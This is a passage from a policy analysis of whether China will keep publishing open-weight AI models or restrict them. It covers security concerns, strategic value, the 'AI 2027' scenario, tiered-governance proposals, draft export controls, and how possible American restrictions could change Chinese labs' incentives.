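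The point about surveillance is the strongest of these. Small models run on cheap computers, and people can retrain a model to remove its political limits, but a dissident who has written a leaflet with AI still has to distribute it under surveillance. If Beijing restricted who could download open weights inside China, or punished people for removing the censorship, that would suggest officials fear dissidents more than Webster thinks.

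Webster considers hacking a more plausible reason. But a better model would create a new threat to China only if it reached someone who wanted to attack China, had the necessary skill and computing power, and could not already do so with existing tools. Webster doesn't know whether such people exist. A serious attack that used a Chinese open model against a Chinese bank or power company would suggest that they do.

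A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Webster notes that they could respond without banning open weights, for example by making developers remove dangerous information from training data. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations told him that a major incident could lead officials to stop only the most advanced open releases.

Officials may also think they can wait. American labs are ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first, which could give China time to block its own companies' releases. The Mythos case suggests that this time would be short. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, Chinese officials began talking to companies in June, and the draft export controls appeared in October, a month after the American developer's finding about Z.ai's model. Officials could issue an informal order much faster than a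 new regulation, but they would have to know which model to stop.

Webster also questions why people keep asking when China will close its models. He compares them with American scholars who spent years asking when China would become democratic, and suggests studying what Chinese officials actually do. But the question became more practical two months later, when the ministries published their draft.

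### Models as a strategic asset

The state could also restrict models because they are valuable, even if they are not especially dangerous. Officials already limit some researchers' travel, and they made Meta give up Manus. But these measures applied to people and company ownership, and neither stopped a Chinese lab from publishing weights.

Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times that Beijing is showing it can cut off open models without yet doing so. The October registrations fit that view, because DeepSeek and MiniMax had to report their releases but could go ahead with them. Beijing can use the threat in negotiations without carrying it out, although foreign companies may start looking for other suppliers once they take it seriously.

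If Beijing automatically licensed several models in the world's top ten, without delays or private requests to wait, the threat would be less credible. A single refusal would support Thorbecke's view that Beijing is prepared to use its power, but would not show that it planned to close every model.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Most of the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share their methods, data and chips. The government builds them a secure site beside a nuclear power station and sends most new chips there. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's best model.

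The Chinese industry was still competitive and fairly open in mid-2026. Moonshot and Alibaba launched rival flagship models within three weeks of each other. DeepSeek raised money mainly from its founder and private companies, and the commerce ministry consulted the labs about export rules instead of merging the companies. Chinese companies also published the weights of several of their strongest models, which would make little sense if the state were trying to hide the country's progress.

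The scenario was more accurate on other points. It put DeepCent about six months behind the American leader, which is within the range of recent estimates for Chinese models. It also predicted a chip shortage and greater official control over researchers. American officials accuse Chinese labs of copying American models, though mostly by distillation rather than by stealing weights.

A centralised project could still begin later or already exist in secret. The most visible sign would probably be well-known researchers leaving several companies at about the same time and no longer publishing. But China could also have secrecy without centralising development, because the draft export controls would let officials keep particular model weights in the country while the companies that made them kept competing.

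### A mixture of open and closed models

The Strategist expects China to have both open and closed models and says nobody should be surprised if it withholds one "of unprecedented power". That is probably right but hard to disprove, because China already had both kinds in 2025. A more useful prediction is that labs will publish their weaker models and withhold their strongest.

Cheung and Wang expect a system of this kind, which they call tiered governance. They describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a meeting of legal experts in May 2026:

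- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only have to file information with the government.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face real export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

The October draft also has levels of control, but it is more lenient than Chen's proposal because open releases of restricted models could get automatic licences. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any weights that could help someone find software flaws or make biological or chemical weapons. Taken literally, the ban would probably cover every leading Chinese model, since finding flaws is now part of being good at programming.

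As of early December 2026, whether a model was published depended mainly on which company made it. Moonshot had published its strongest model, while ByteDance and Baidu had not published theirs. DeepSeek's new policy could lead it to publish its weaker models and withhold its stronger ones, but it has not yet said that it has withheld a model under the policy. MiniMax may be an earlier example of this split if it keeps M4 private after publishing the smaller M3.1 Flash. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all kept releasing their best language models for a year after the final export rules took effect, the prediction that labs will withhold their strongest models would be wrong about the companies that matter most.

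### How American restrictions could change the choice

The US government has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel approved listing DeepSeek but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

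Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. Sharma writes that officials were considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions an option. On 30 July, Senator Tom Cotton demanded that companies doing business with the government stop using Chinese open models.

American technology companies objected in August. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, urged the government not to restrict access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and start-ups save money by using them. Science and Technology Daily quotes an analyst at OpenRouter who said Chinese models were 60% to 80% cheaper than leading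 American ones.

Washington has since favoured milder measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the administration discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the House committees went further and recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

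Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious chokepoint for the largest models.

The effect on a Chinese lab would depend on what Washington restricted:

| American measure | What the lab would lose | Likely effect on its reasons to publish |
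|---|---|---|
| Users must disclose Chinese models | Some cautious users | Slightly weaker |
| Government contractors may not use them | Users and prestige, but little direct revenue | Somewhat weaker |
| Ban on Chinese APIs only | American API customers | Stronger, because weights would be the only way to reach Americans |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Fees from American cloud companies | Weaker, especially for Moonshot |
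| Entity List | Some American technology | Uncertain |

The effect of American sanctions on openness is uncertain. China's supercomputing centres disclosed less when they faced sanctions, but Z.ai has published its main models since it was put on the Entity List in January 2025. Unlike the centres, Z.ai needs foreign developers to notice its models.

If a broad ban kept American companies from using Chinese models, Beijing would lose less influence by withholding them, and it might do so in retaliation. Or Beijing might encourage labs to publish more for developing countries, where a U.S. ban would have less effect. If Chinese labs kept publishing as before despite a ban, that would show that access to American users matters less to them than the industry letters assumed.
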